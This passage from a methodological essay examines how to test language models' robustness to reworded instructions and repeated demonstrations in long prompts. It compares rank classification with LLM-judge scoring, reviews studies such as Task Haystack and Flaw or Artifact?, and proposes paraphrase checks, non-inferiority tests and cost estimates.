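Xu and colleagues scored Task Haystack by rank classification, which selects the candidate answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write one.

1. The model processes the prompt up to the last "Answer:" and computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The tester keeps the 100 most likely tokens.
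3. The tester looks in that list for the first token of each allowed answer, here "positive" and "negative". The one with the higher probability counts as the model's answer.

The first token is enough to identify the answer because Xu and colleagues chose labels that begin with different tokens within each task. They also left out chat templates, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. They expected chat models to work without them, and low absolute scores matter less in a test that compares each model only with itself.

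The next table shows how this method can go wrong, using invented probabilities for the positive review "Quieter than my old one, and it pours without dripping".

| Form of the answer (invented figures) | Original instruction | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| "negative" | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| "Positive" | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| "Negative" | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| A sentence such as "The opinion is positive" | 0.06 | 0.31 |
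| A sentence such as "The opinion is negative" | 0.02 | 0.09 |

With either wording, the probability of a positive verdict adds up to 0.75, so the model's judgement is the same. Rank classification uses only the first two rows, because "Positive" with a capital letter is a different token. With the original instruction, it compares 0.60 with 0.20 and records "positive". With the paraphrase, it compares 0.04 with 0.06 and wrongly records "negative".

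The example is extreme, because demonstrations show the model what form the answer should take, and the risk is greatest without them. Given only an instruction, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 58.8% on the 16 main tasks of Task Haystack, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 78.4%. One example per class raised the base version to 81.7%. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the base model could already do many of the tasks and that the examples helped mainly by showing which answers the test accepts.

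Rank classification can also hide mistakes. In a long prompt with many tasks, the model's most likely next token might be "spam", a label from another task. The tester ignores that token and gives the model credit if it ranks the correct label, "positive", above "negative", even though a user would have received the answer "spam".

Both errors can occur only when the most likely token overall is not one of the allowed labels. If it is one of them, a model that always writes its most likely token will start with that label, and rank classification will record the same answer.

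### Rigid scoring compared with a language model as judge

Earlier research gave good reason to expect that a prompt's format would have large effects. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and three colleagues published a study of how superficial features of a prompt affect language models. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites accuracy swings of up to 76 points from formatting alone. Such findings made sensitivity to prompts look like a basic weakness of models at the time.

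Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, questioned this view. They tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond). The other three required written answers: MATH, NarrativeQA (on novels and film scripts) and SimpleQA (on short factual questions).

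For each benchmark, GPT-4o generated 12 prompt templates that kept the question and changed the text around it. The multiple-choice templates vary more than ordinary paraphrases. Four number the options instead of lettering them, and five require the answer in a set form, such as "I have chosen option [choice]".

Hua and colleagues then scored the models in two ways. The first, rigid method varied by benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, it compared the probabilities of the options, much as rank classification does. For NarrativeQA, it counted the words an answer shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got only half credit when the reference was "50 years". In the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and judged whether the two answers matched.

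The largest contrast was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Random guessing among four options would score 25%. Most of this apparent sensitivity disappeared when the judge scored the same model on the same templates. Accuracy then averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

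Instructions to answer in a form such as "I have chosen option [choice]" may explain some of the low scores. A model that follows this instruction starts its answer with "I", so a scoring method that looks for the option letter at the start penalises the model for following the instruction.

Hua and colleagues also measured whether different templates rank the models in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates produce the same order and averages 0 when the orders are unrelated. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates. The last column shows how many questions one model got right with some templates and wrong with others. These counts come from a separate check, in which three students marked the model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

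| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 34% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 32% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 12% |

The correlations for the multiple-choice benchmarks cover only the four open-weight models. When Hua and colleagues added the three closed models, the judge's correlation on GPQA Diamond rose from 0.50 to 0.90. Much of the agreement in that larger group probably comes from wide gaps between strong and weak models, which changing the template is unlikely to reverse.

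Rigid scoring can be stable. On MATH, the scoring program can recognise that two expressions are mathematically equal, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2's score varied much less under rigid scoring than the scores of the other three open-weight models. The instability therefore comes from scoring methods that reject correct answers, which a well-designed program can avoid doing.

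Two older models showed the same effect. For Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 points under rigid scoring to 1.8 with the judge, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. For the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 1.0. Hua and colleagues conclude that the variability always came from the evaluation, not from a flaw in older models that newer ones have fixed.

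This conclusion is too strong for individual answers. Across all six benchmarks, the model's correctness depended on the template for 27% of the questions, even though people had marked the answers. Hua and colleagues count this as minimal variation. Twelve templates give a model many chances to err, so the figure would be lower for any two of them. But this variation would still matter to a user who asks a question once, in one wording. Faghih and colleagues also found that rewording questions changed many answers but left the averages stable.

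### How far the judge can be trusted

A judge that is itself a language model may be sensitive to wording too. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this for 25 models on 880 items. The judges had to decide whether a statement was true, rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choose the more relevant of two passages, or choose the better of two responses. Each item came with two instructions meant to ask for the same thing. One pair for factual statements reads:

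```
Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only.

Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO.
```

A judge can also disagree with itself when it gets exactly the same prompt twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore repeated the prompts and calculated

ΔJSS = agreement across wordings − agreement across identical repeats

where JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score. Claude Haiku, for instance, gave the same coherence rating in 99.8% of identical repeats but in only 79.2% of reworded pairs, so rewording cost it 20.6 points of agreement.

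Among judges consistent enough with themselves to measure, rewording led to average losses of 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual statements, 4.5 for the choice between responses and 3.4 for relevance. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat losses under 2 points as unimportant. After accounting for the tendency of models from the same developer to share weaknesses, only the losses for coherence and factual statements were clearly above that threshold. Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, on which a small shift can change the rating. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Some of the remaining loss may come from slight differences in meaning between the paired instructions, since nobody independently checked that they were equivalent.

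Bellibatlu and colleagues present this as a reply to Hua and colleagues, arguing that a judge shouldn't replace rigid scoring until its own sensitivity is known. The warning is fair, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* was given the correct answer and only had to compare responses with it, which is much easier than rating coherence. Its instructions also stayed the same across the 12 templates, so their wording couldn't directly produce or remove differences between templates.

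The human check also supports the judge. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with the students was 0.92 over all benchmarks. Agreement was lower on NarrativeQA (0.67), but the students agreed with one another only slightly more there (0.69). The choice of judge did matter in one case. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

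### Software that expects a fixed format

Whether a wrong format is a real failure depends on how the answer is used. Someone sorting reviews by hand can use "The opinion is positive" as easily as "positive", but a program that accepts only "positive" or "negative" may discard the longer answer or stop working.

Bellibatlu and colleagues had this problem too, because their program accepted only fixed labels. It could read all of Claude Sonnet's coherence ratings, but it could not read 22% of the model's answers when the task was to choose between two passages, or 43% when the task was to choose between two responses. The 43% comes from a run that ended early and covered only 44 of 260 prompts.

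A rewording that changes the output format causes real problems for a program that depends on that format, so rigid scoring should count the change as a failure. But that failure is weak evidence about whether the model understood the task. Xu and colleagues drew a conclusion about understanding from their paraphrase results, so the objection about scoring applies to that conclusion.

### Models that already know the test

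Training on the test items is a separate source of error. If a benchmark question and its answer were in a model's training data, the model may answer the original correctly from memory but fail on a rewording. Its score then drops even though the rewording did not make the question harder.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, looked for this effect in about 300 questions from each of two school science benchmarks, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the questions for each other, so that neither answered questions in its own style. The answer options stayed the same.

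| Model | Question set | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |

Navarro Carranza reports no significance test, but the 6-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. On 300 questions, it means 18 fewer correct answers. By McNemar's test, that is significant at the 5% level unless more than 84 questions switched between right and wrong (18²/84 ≈ 3.86, above the required 3.84).

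The cause is harder to establish. Navarro Carranza didn't check whether the questions were in the models' training data. Automatic checks tested the rewordings for length and for whether they differed from the original, but not for meaning. A manual inspection found that some added or left out information. Some errors also seem to come from the rigid answer format. The model had to return a letter and a short explanation in a structured form within 32 tokens, which leaves little room.

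The contrast with *Flaw or Artifact?* is still suggestive, because both studies used ARC-Challenge. Accuracy under the judge hardly moved when only the text around the questions changed, but accuracy fell by 6 points or more when the questions themselves changed. Either memorised questions or flawed rewordings would produce this pattern.

In Task Haystack, familiarity should have the opposite effect, making models look more robust than they are. Xu and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the original wording. The original and the paraphrase also used the same test inputs. A model that already knew the task would therefore depend less on the prompt, whichever wording it received. Mistral-7B, for example, passed tasks from widely used datasets such as BoolQ and Yahoo Answers but failed a less popular news task in every order.

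Xu and colleagues therefore warn that training on the tasks can distort both accuracy and the pass rate, and ask users of the benchmark to investigate and report any such training. They add that developers could raise their pass rates by training on prompts laid out like those in Task Haystack. Their separate results for tasks that a model learned from examples are less vulnerable to distortion from training on the tasks, because a model that already knew a task would have gained little from extra examples.

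### Which long-prompt findings the objection weakens

The loss of about 1 point from paraphrased instructions is the most exposed. The figures for the older Mistral-7B-Instruct give a rough idea of how large an effect scoring could have. If the standard deviation across wordings is σ on each of 16 tasks, and the tasks vary independently, the average difference between two wordings will typically be

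√2 × σ / √16 ≈ 0.35σ

This comes to 1.4 points using the 3.9 points found under rigid scoring, and 0.35 using the 1.0 point found under the judge. Mistral-7B's loss of 0.9 points in Task Haystack lies between the two, so scoring could account for much of it. Scoring probably contributes less than the rigid figure suggests, because Task Haystack's prompts contain demonstrations that set the answer format, and the paraphrases don't ask for a new one.

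The missing short-prompt comparison would remove this effect only if the effect were equally large in short and long prompts. It may not be, because demonstrations have less influence in the long prompt and so may also affect the format less there.

The scores in *LIFBENCH* are also vulnerable, because they include partial credit for format.

The objection applies less to the loss from repeated examples. With about 16 copies, the prompt shows the correct answer format well over a hundred times, so the model is unlikely to answer in another format. Repetition could still shift probability from one allowed label to the other through the self-reinforcement that Yan and colleagues described. That would be a real error, because the model would write the wrong label if asked for an answer.

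Scoring explains little of the large gap between long and short prompts in Task Haystack, because both prompts use the same labels and scoring. The other tasks in the long prompt might draw probability away from the allowed labels, but a model that answers with another task's label, such as "spam", has failed. Rank classification may even hide that failure, because it compares only the allowed labels. Retrieval also brought Mistral-7B and FILM-7B back to their short-prompt accuracy without any change to the scoring.

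There is little reason to think that scoring explains the losses in NoLiMa either. The answer is a character's name, which can be written in only a few ways, and the questions stayed the same as the text grew longer.

*Flaw or Artifact?* offers only limited evidence on long prompts, and it comes from NarrativeQA, whose stories are too long for three of the four open-weight models. Average scores under the judge stayed fairly stable across the NarrativeQA templates, even though one is styled as a game show and another as a military briefing. But each prompt contains a single story and no demonstrations, so the model never has to find the right task among others. Hua and colleagues also did not ask the same questions with a shortened story, which would have shown whether sensitivity to wording grows with length.

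## How should robustness to rewording and repetition be tested?

When a model does worse after a rewording, the new instruction may ask for something slightly different, the prompt may be too long for the model, or the scoring program may reject the answer's format. No experiment so far rules out all of these. A laboratory could do so by adding checked paraphrases, more conditions and a different statistical test to Task Haystack, which already pairs every long prompt with a short one.

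### Writing and checking the paraphrases

The number of wordings a test needs depends on how much accuracy varies between them. Suppose the accuracies for single wordings have a standard deviation of σ. By the normal approximation, the average over n randomly chosen wordings has a 90% chance of lying within ε of the average over all possible wordings if

n = (1.645σ / ε)²

For ε = 1 point, that means 11 wordings if σ is 2 points, 25 if it is 3 and 133 if it is 7. These values of σ are realistic, since *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five large models on three benchmarks and found standard deviations from under 1 point to about 7. Its prompts also varied in layout, so the spread for paraphrases alone may be smaller. Twenty wordings per instruction is a reasonable start, enough for a σ of up to 2.7 points. Hua and colleagues used 12 templates and report that their results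 on ARC-Challenge closely matched those from more than 100.

The wordings should also differ in known ways, so that the tester can see which kind of change does harm. For the kettle reviews, five wordings of each of these types would make 20:

- The words stay but their order changes, as in "Is the review negative or positive? Decide."
- Synonyms replace some of the words, as in "Judge whether the comment is positive or negative."
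- A question replaces the command, as in "Is this review positive or negative?"
- Almost no content words remain, as in "Label the customer's opinion as in the examples."

If accuracy falls only with the last type, the model probably relies on shared words. That inference depends on all four types having the same meaning, which Chroma could not ensure in its experiment on similarity.

Changes to the answer format should be measured separately from rewording. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of 15 small open-weight models, ran every question with five prompt variants but excluded the format change from its measure of spread because it interfered with the scoring software on ARC-Challenge. The measure did include a variant that adds three examples. The effect of added examples should also be measured separately, because examples give the model new information and a gain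 from them is not instability.

Two people who did not write the paraphrases should then check each one. A stronger check is to have one group of people label 50 reviews under the original instruction and another group label the same 50 under the paraphrase. If people disagree more between the groups than within them, the paraphrase probably changed the task.

An automatic entailment check can remove bad candidate rewordings before people see them. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The tester should check entailment in both directions, as Faghih and colleagues did for reworded questions. For example, anyone who follows the rewording "Decide whether the review is positive or negative and give a reason" has also followed the original instruction, so a check in that direction alone would accept it. A check in the other direction would reject it,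 because the original doesn't ask for a reason. Entailment classifiers compare statements, so the tester first has to turn each instruction into one, such as "The task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative."

Testers can also use short prompts to check paraphrases. If several models do worse with a paraphrase even when the prompt has only one set of demonstrations, the paraphrase may be unclear, and people should review it again. But testers shouldn't discard a wording just because the model under test does badly with it, since removing the wordings the model misunderstands would make it look robust. They should keep every wording that people accept and report the performance drop on short prompts next to the drop on long prompts.

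### Crossing wording, prompt and copies

The main design varies three things independently: whether the final instruction repeats the original or rewords it, whether the prompt contains one task or 16, and how many times the tested demonstrations appear (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16). This gives 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 conditions. The original instruction always appears above the demonstrations, in both the one-task and 16-task prompts.

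For each number of copies, the tester can calculate E, the extra loss that a paraphrase causes in the long prompt compared with the single-task prompt. The value for one copy is the comparison missing from Task Haystack. The other values show whether repetition and rewording affect each other, which separate experiments cannot show. If rewording lowers the score in the long prompt by 4 points with one copy but only 1 point with four, the extra copies may have made the demonstrations easier to find. If the loss grows instead, repetition may have made the model rely more on the exact wording.

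All the long prompts should be the same length. With four shots, one task takes about 1,000 tokens, so 15 other tasks and 16 copies of the tested one take about 31,000. When there are fewer copies, the tester should fill the space at the start with unrelated text. The last copy should stay the same distance from the end, so that recency doesn't change with the number of copies.

The single-task prompts grow with each copy, from about 1,000 tokens to 16,000, so they need two controls at every length. One puts unrelated text before a single copy of the demonstrations. The other fills the space with new examples of the same task. The table shows how accuracy should change, compared with one copy in a short prompt, if 16 copies do harm.

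| Prompt of about 16,000 tokens | If length is the cause | If repetition is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 16 copies | Falls | Falls |
| Unrelated text, then one copy | Falls | Stays about the same |
| New examples throughout | Falls, or rises little | Rises |

Unrelated text can also distract a model, so a fall in the middle row alone would not prove that length caused it. The control with new examples contains nothing irrelevant, but it requires 64 labelled examples per class, and a model may learn nothing more from them. Using both controls is therefore more informative than using either alone.

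The order of the demonstrations should change from copy to copy, because a fixed order lets the model continue a repeating sequence of labels. An extra run with a fixed order at 16 copies would measure how much harm this does. Another run should repeat the whole prompt twice, including the new review. Leviathan and colleagues saw gains from that kind of repetition, and Task Haystack did not test it.

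None of this helps if the model ignores the demonstrations. The tester should therefore include Xu and colleagues' Remove condition, which deletes the demonstrations, and focus on tasks where this clearly lowers accuracy. Choosing those tasks with one set of demonstrations and testing with another keeps lucky scores from influencing the choice.

### Measures and what they miss

Let Sᵢ be accuracy with wording i, for n wordings. The simplest summaries are

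mean = (S₁ + … + Sₙ) / n

worst case = the smallest Sᵢ

range = the largest Sᵢ − the smallest Sᵢ

The mean predicts how well a model serves many users with different habits, but it can hide one very bad wording. Accuracies of 80, 80, 80, 80 and 60% average 76%, the same as five accuracies of 76%. The worst case reveals the bad wording, but it tends to look worse with more wordings. If wording had no effect and chance alone produced a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between the best and worst wordings would average about 4.7 points with five wordings and 7.5 with 20. The standard deviation doesn't tend to grow with the number of wordings, so it is better for comparing studies that test different numbers of them.

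All of these use accuracy, so they miss changes that cancel out. The tester should also count how many answers switch between right and wrong when the prompt changes, and subtract the number that switch when the model gets the identical prompt twice.

A model can also change its answer from one wrong label to another, or become less sure of the same answer. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose an index that includes both. For N wordings x₁ to x_N of one question and the model's responses y₁ to y_N, they calculate

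ψ = [1 / (N(N − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) )|

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response yⱼ. Each term asks how much more or less likely a response becomes when another wording replaces the one that produced it. POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions. Suppose a model answers "positive" to two wordings, with a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. Accuracy is the same, but ψ is |log(0.6/0.9)| ≈ 0.41.

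On MMLU questions, one demonstration lowered Mistral-7B's index for paraphrases from 0.108 to 0.046, which fits the earlier evidence that demonstrations reduce the effect of wording. Changing the prompt's layout had a far larger effect than paraphrasing, with an index of 1.222 without demonstrations.

POSIX doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that is always wrong with the same confidence gets a perfect score of zero. It can also count harmless variation as sensitivity, because the index is high when two responses mean the same thing but each is likely under only one wording of the prompt. This may partly explain why Chatterjee and colleagues often found instruction-trained models more sensitive than their base versions, whereas *LIFBENCH* found them more stable, though the models and tasks also differed. POSIX also requires the probability of a given response, which many closed models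 don't provide. With the 21 prompts per question that Chatterjee and colleagues used, it compares 420 pairs of probabilities for each question.

A tester who wants the whole distribution of accuracy across wordings could run every wording on every question, but that is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a method called PromptEval that runs only a small part of the combinations and predicts the rest. It borrows from educational testing, where statisticians estimate the ability of students who answered different questions. In its simplest form, each wording i has a quality θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and

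P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

A wording with θ = 1 gives a 62% chance on a question with β = 0.5, while a wording with θ = 0.5 gives 50%. After fitting these values, the method estimates each wording's accuracy as

Ŝᵢ = (right answers observed + predicted probabilities for the questions not run) / J

where J is the number of questions. It spreads the runs evenly, so that each wording and each question appears about equally often. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution for 100 templates at the cost of running two of them in full, or 2% of the combinations. They suggest reading the 5% quantile as the performance a user with no skill at writing prompts might get, the median as typical, and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve.

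The simple version assumes that a better wording helps on every question, so it can't represent an instruction that helps with plain reviews but confuses the language model on sarcastic ones. The saving depends on having many questions. A Task Haystack task has 100 test inputs, so 2% would be two inputs per wording, far too few to fit the statistical model well. Polo and colleagues also take the pool of prompts as given, so bad paraphrases are included in the distribution along with good ones.

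*ReliableEval* offers a way to estimate how many wordings to run. Lior and colleagues first run a cheap reference model with 100 wordings. They then draw many smaller sets from the 100 and find the smallest size at which 95% of the sets have an average score within 1 point of the average for all 100. Other models need only that many wordings. The size found with Llama-3.1-8B was also large enough for the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B.

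The method applies the same margin, 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, to the variance of the scores. This is much too loose, because the largest variance in the study was 0.0051 and even an estimate of zero would have been within the margin. In practice, the rule guarantees a good estimate of only the mean. A tester who cares about the spread should set a separate margin for it, for example 1 point on the standard deviation.

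### Testing for robustness instead of for a drop

A pass in Task Haystack means that a t-test found no significant drop, but with only five pairs the test often misses real drops. This kind of test assumes that both prompts are equally good and looks for evidence against that, so noisy or scarce data make the model more likely to pass.

A non-inferiority test reverses the assumption. The tester chooses a margin Δ, the largest loss that would not matter in practice, and assumes that the true loss is at least that large. The model passes only if the data rule this out. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes model evaluation in the same way, with the starting assumption that a model's error rate exceeds a set limit. For n pairs with a mean loss of d̄ and a standard deviation of s, the model passes if

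d̄ + t × s / √n < Δ

where t is the one-sided 5% value of the t-distribution, 2.132 for five pairs. The left side is an upper confidence bound on the loss. The next table applies both tests to invented losses on five samples of demonstrations, with a margin of 2 points.

| Losses in points (invented) | Mean loss | Upper bound | Test for a drop | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1.7 | Fails | Passes |
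| 12, 9, 7, 0, −3 | 5 | 11.0 | Passes | Fails |

The non-inferiority test passes the model with a small, steady loss and fails the one that may be losing 11 points, which is what a user would want.

The number of pairs needed follows from the margin. If the true loss is zero, σ is the standard deviation of the differences, and the tester wants a one-sided 5% level and an 80% chance of a pass, then

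n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × σ / Δ)²

With Δ = 2 points and σ = 3 points, n is (2.487 × 1.5)² ≈ 13.9, or about 14 pairs. The t-test needs 16 because it estimates σ from the same data. With only five pairs, a perfectly robust model would pass about a third of the time. If the true loss is 1 point, only 1 point of the margin remains, and the normal approximation gives 56 pairs.

A standard deviation of 3 points is plausible. Suppose each pair is tested on 100 inputs, and rewording changes whether the model is right on 9% of them, in random directions. The difference in accuracy will then have a standard deviation of √(0.09/100), or 3 points. Testing each pair on more inputs would reduce the standard deviation.

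The pairs must also vary in everything the conclusion should cover. If all 16 use the same paraphrase, the result applies only to that paraphrase. With 20 wordings per instruction, each pair can have its own wording, sample of demonstrations and task order. Using 20 such pairs also raises a robust model's chance of passing to nearly 90%. Ideally, each pair would also have its own test inputs.

The tester should justify the margin in writing before seeing any results. The margin has to be well below the benefit of the demonstrations. Deleting them from the long prompt lowered Mistral-7B's score by 3.3 points, so with a margin of 4 points, a model that made no use of its demonstrations could pass. A margin of 2 points is less than two thirds of that benefit, and even this may be too large.

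In Xu and colleagues' results, Mistral-7B lost 0.9 points from paraphrases and FILM-7B lost 3.1 points from repeated examples. With a margin of 2 points, Mistral-7B would count as robust to paraphrases if the standard error of its loss were below about 0.67 points, but the published averages don't show the standard error. FILM-7B would fail whatever the standard error, because its loss is larger than the margin.

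A model with an 80% chance of passing each of 16 independent tasks has less than a 3% chance of passing them all. To claim robustness on every task, the tester would need about 35 pairs for each. Otherwise, the report should give the share of tasks passed and the upper bound for each task.

### Scoring and repeated runs

Besides rank classification, tests should score each answer by exact match and with a judge model. Exact match records whether a program could use the answer as written, while the judge is given the correct answer to compare against. If a rewording lowers the exact-match score but not the judge's score, the problem is the answer's format. If it lowers both, the model has probably got the task wrong.

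The judge needs checking too. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that a judge's bias is hard to estimate without correct labels from another source. Using the same judge to compare two wordings largely cancels out a constant bias, but not one that varies with the wording. Human graders should therefore mark a separate sample of answers for each wording.

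The tester should run the whole comparison with reasoning on and off. Reasoning often removes the benefit of repeating a prompt, and it might also remove the losses from repeated demonstrations or reworded instructions. The tester should use the same output length limit for both settings and record how many tokens the model used, since some models reason in their answers even with reasoning off.

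Reasoning models usually generate tokens with some randomness, so one run may not be typical. If a model is right on a question with probability p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. Results are therefore noisiest on the questions where the model is least sure, which are also the questions where a rewording is most likely to change the answer.

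In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of whether Llama-3.1-8B refuses harmful requests, a single run agreed with the majority of 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three runs did so on 95%. That makes three runs a sensible minimum. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to set the number for a particular test. The tester runs 100 questions ten times each, then chooses K runs per question so that

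average variance within a question / K

is much smaller than the variance between questions. If these variances are 0.06 and 0.12, five runs reduce the first to 0.012, a tenth of the second, and further runs add little.

### Longer prompts, written answers and agents

With 64 tasks and eight shots, a Task Haystack prompt would reach 128,000 tokens, four times the longest that Xu and colleagues tried. The texts prepared for *LIFBENCH* are long enough for prompts of 2 million tokens. A tester could use prompt lengths of 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, plus a length near the model's limit. The number of shots should stay the same at every length, so that the short-prompt baseline doesn't rise as well.

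Classification is the easiest task to score, but many users ask for summaries, code or structured data. Programs can check some of these outputs without a judge. When a *LIFBENCH* task requires JSON, its scoring program checks first the symbols, then whether the output can be read as JSON, and then whether the contents are right. Reporting each stage separately would show whether a reworded instruction affected the format or the content. Repeated demonstrations could cause new kinds of errors in these tasks, since a model that writes freely may copy an example instead of answering.

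An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools, can be less robust than its individual decisions suggest. If a rewording has a 99% chance of leaving each of 20 decisions unchanged, and the decisions are independent, the whole sequence stays the same only 82% of the time. The tester should score the final result as well as the steps, because two different sequences may both succeed. Repetition is also common in agents' work, as when an agent opens the same file several times. Its effect is worth testing on real logs, with and without the duplicates.

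In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) applied several of these steps to small decisions inside agents, such as whether to approve a command or which tool to use. They fixed the prompts, the measures and a threshold for each task before testing, and a model passed only if its confidence bound cleared the threshold. They repeated the test with three paraphrases of each prompt. The model failed in all 112 combinations of task, model and wording, so no paraphrase changed a verdict. This is weak evidence of robustness because most of the models were far below the thresholds. A few average scores did cross a threshold, but not consistently across wordings.

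### Steps that recent benchmarks include

*LIFBENCH* lists nine earlier benchmarks, five for long prompts and four for following instructions, none of which measured stability. It comes closest to the design above because it tests different wordings at different prompt lengths, up to 128,000 tokens. But its prompts contain no demonstrations, so it can't test the effect of repeating them.

Most later work covers one or two steps. *AutoEvoEval* (2025), for example, automatically rewords and restructures test questions with fixed answers, then measures how much of its original performance a model keeps. When several kinds of change were combined, Llama-3.1-8B kept about 42% on average, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 80 to 90%. Some changes restructure the question and may make it harder, so the loss may not be due to wording alone.

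| Benchmark or study | Step it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *ReliableEval* | A rule for the number of wordings | Long prompts, repeated examples |
| *AutoEvoEval* | Many types of change, alone and combined | Written answers |
| *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* | Format changes kept apart | Long prompts, repeated examples |
| Hu and Ramachandran | Confidence bound against a fixed threshold, agent tasks | Reasoning, repeated examples |
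| Faghih and colleagues | Entailment in both directions, human check | Reworded task instructions |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Comparison with identical repeats | Independent check of the paraphrases |

### Cost

Running Task Haystack on a 7-billion-parameter model with 16 tasks and eight shots takes roughly 8 GPU-hours. The OpenAI runs in the original study cost about $8,000.

This design has 20 main conditions and eight length controls. With 16 tasks, 20 pairs and 100 test inputs, it requires 896,000 answers. If compute is proportional to prompt length, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 90 GPU-hours. Reasoning and repeated runs would multiply that figure. People would also have to review 320 paraphrases.

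Most of the computation in long prompts is avoidable. In Task Haystack, a run with 16 tasks needs 40,000 long prompts, which at 32,000 tokens each contain 1.28 billion tokens. But these prompts share only 25 long texts (five samples of demonstrations for each of five task orders), followed by different endings. Because of causal attention, the software can process each long text once, store the result and reuse it for every ending, which reduces the long text to process to 800,000 tokens. Extra paraphrases add little computation, because they change only the end of the prompt. Reuse saves less when testing extra copies of the demonstrations, because each number of copies needs a new long text for each task.

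A laboratory with less money could start with eight tasks and 1, 4 and 16 copies, which would take under 30 GPU-hours by the same estimate. It could then use the standard deviation measured in this smaller study to calculate how many pairs the full study needs.
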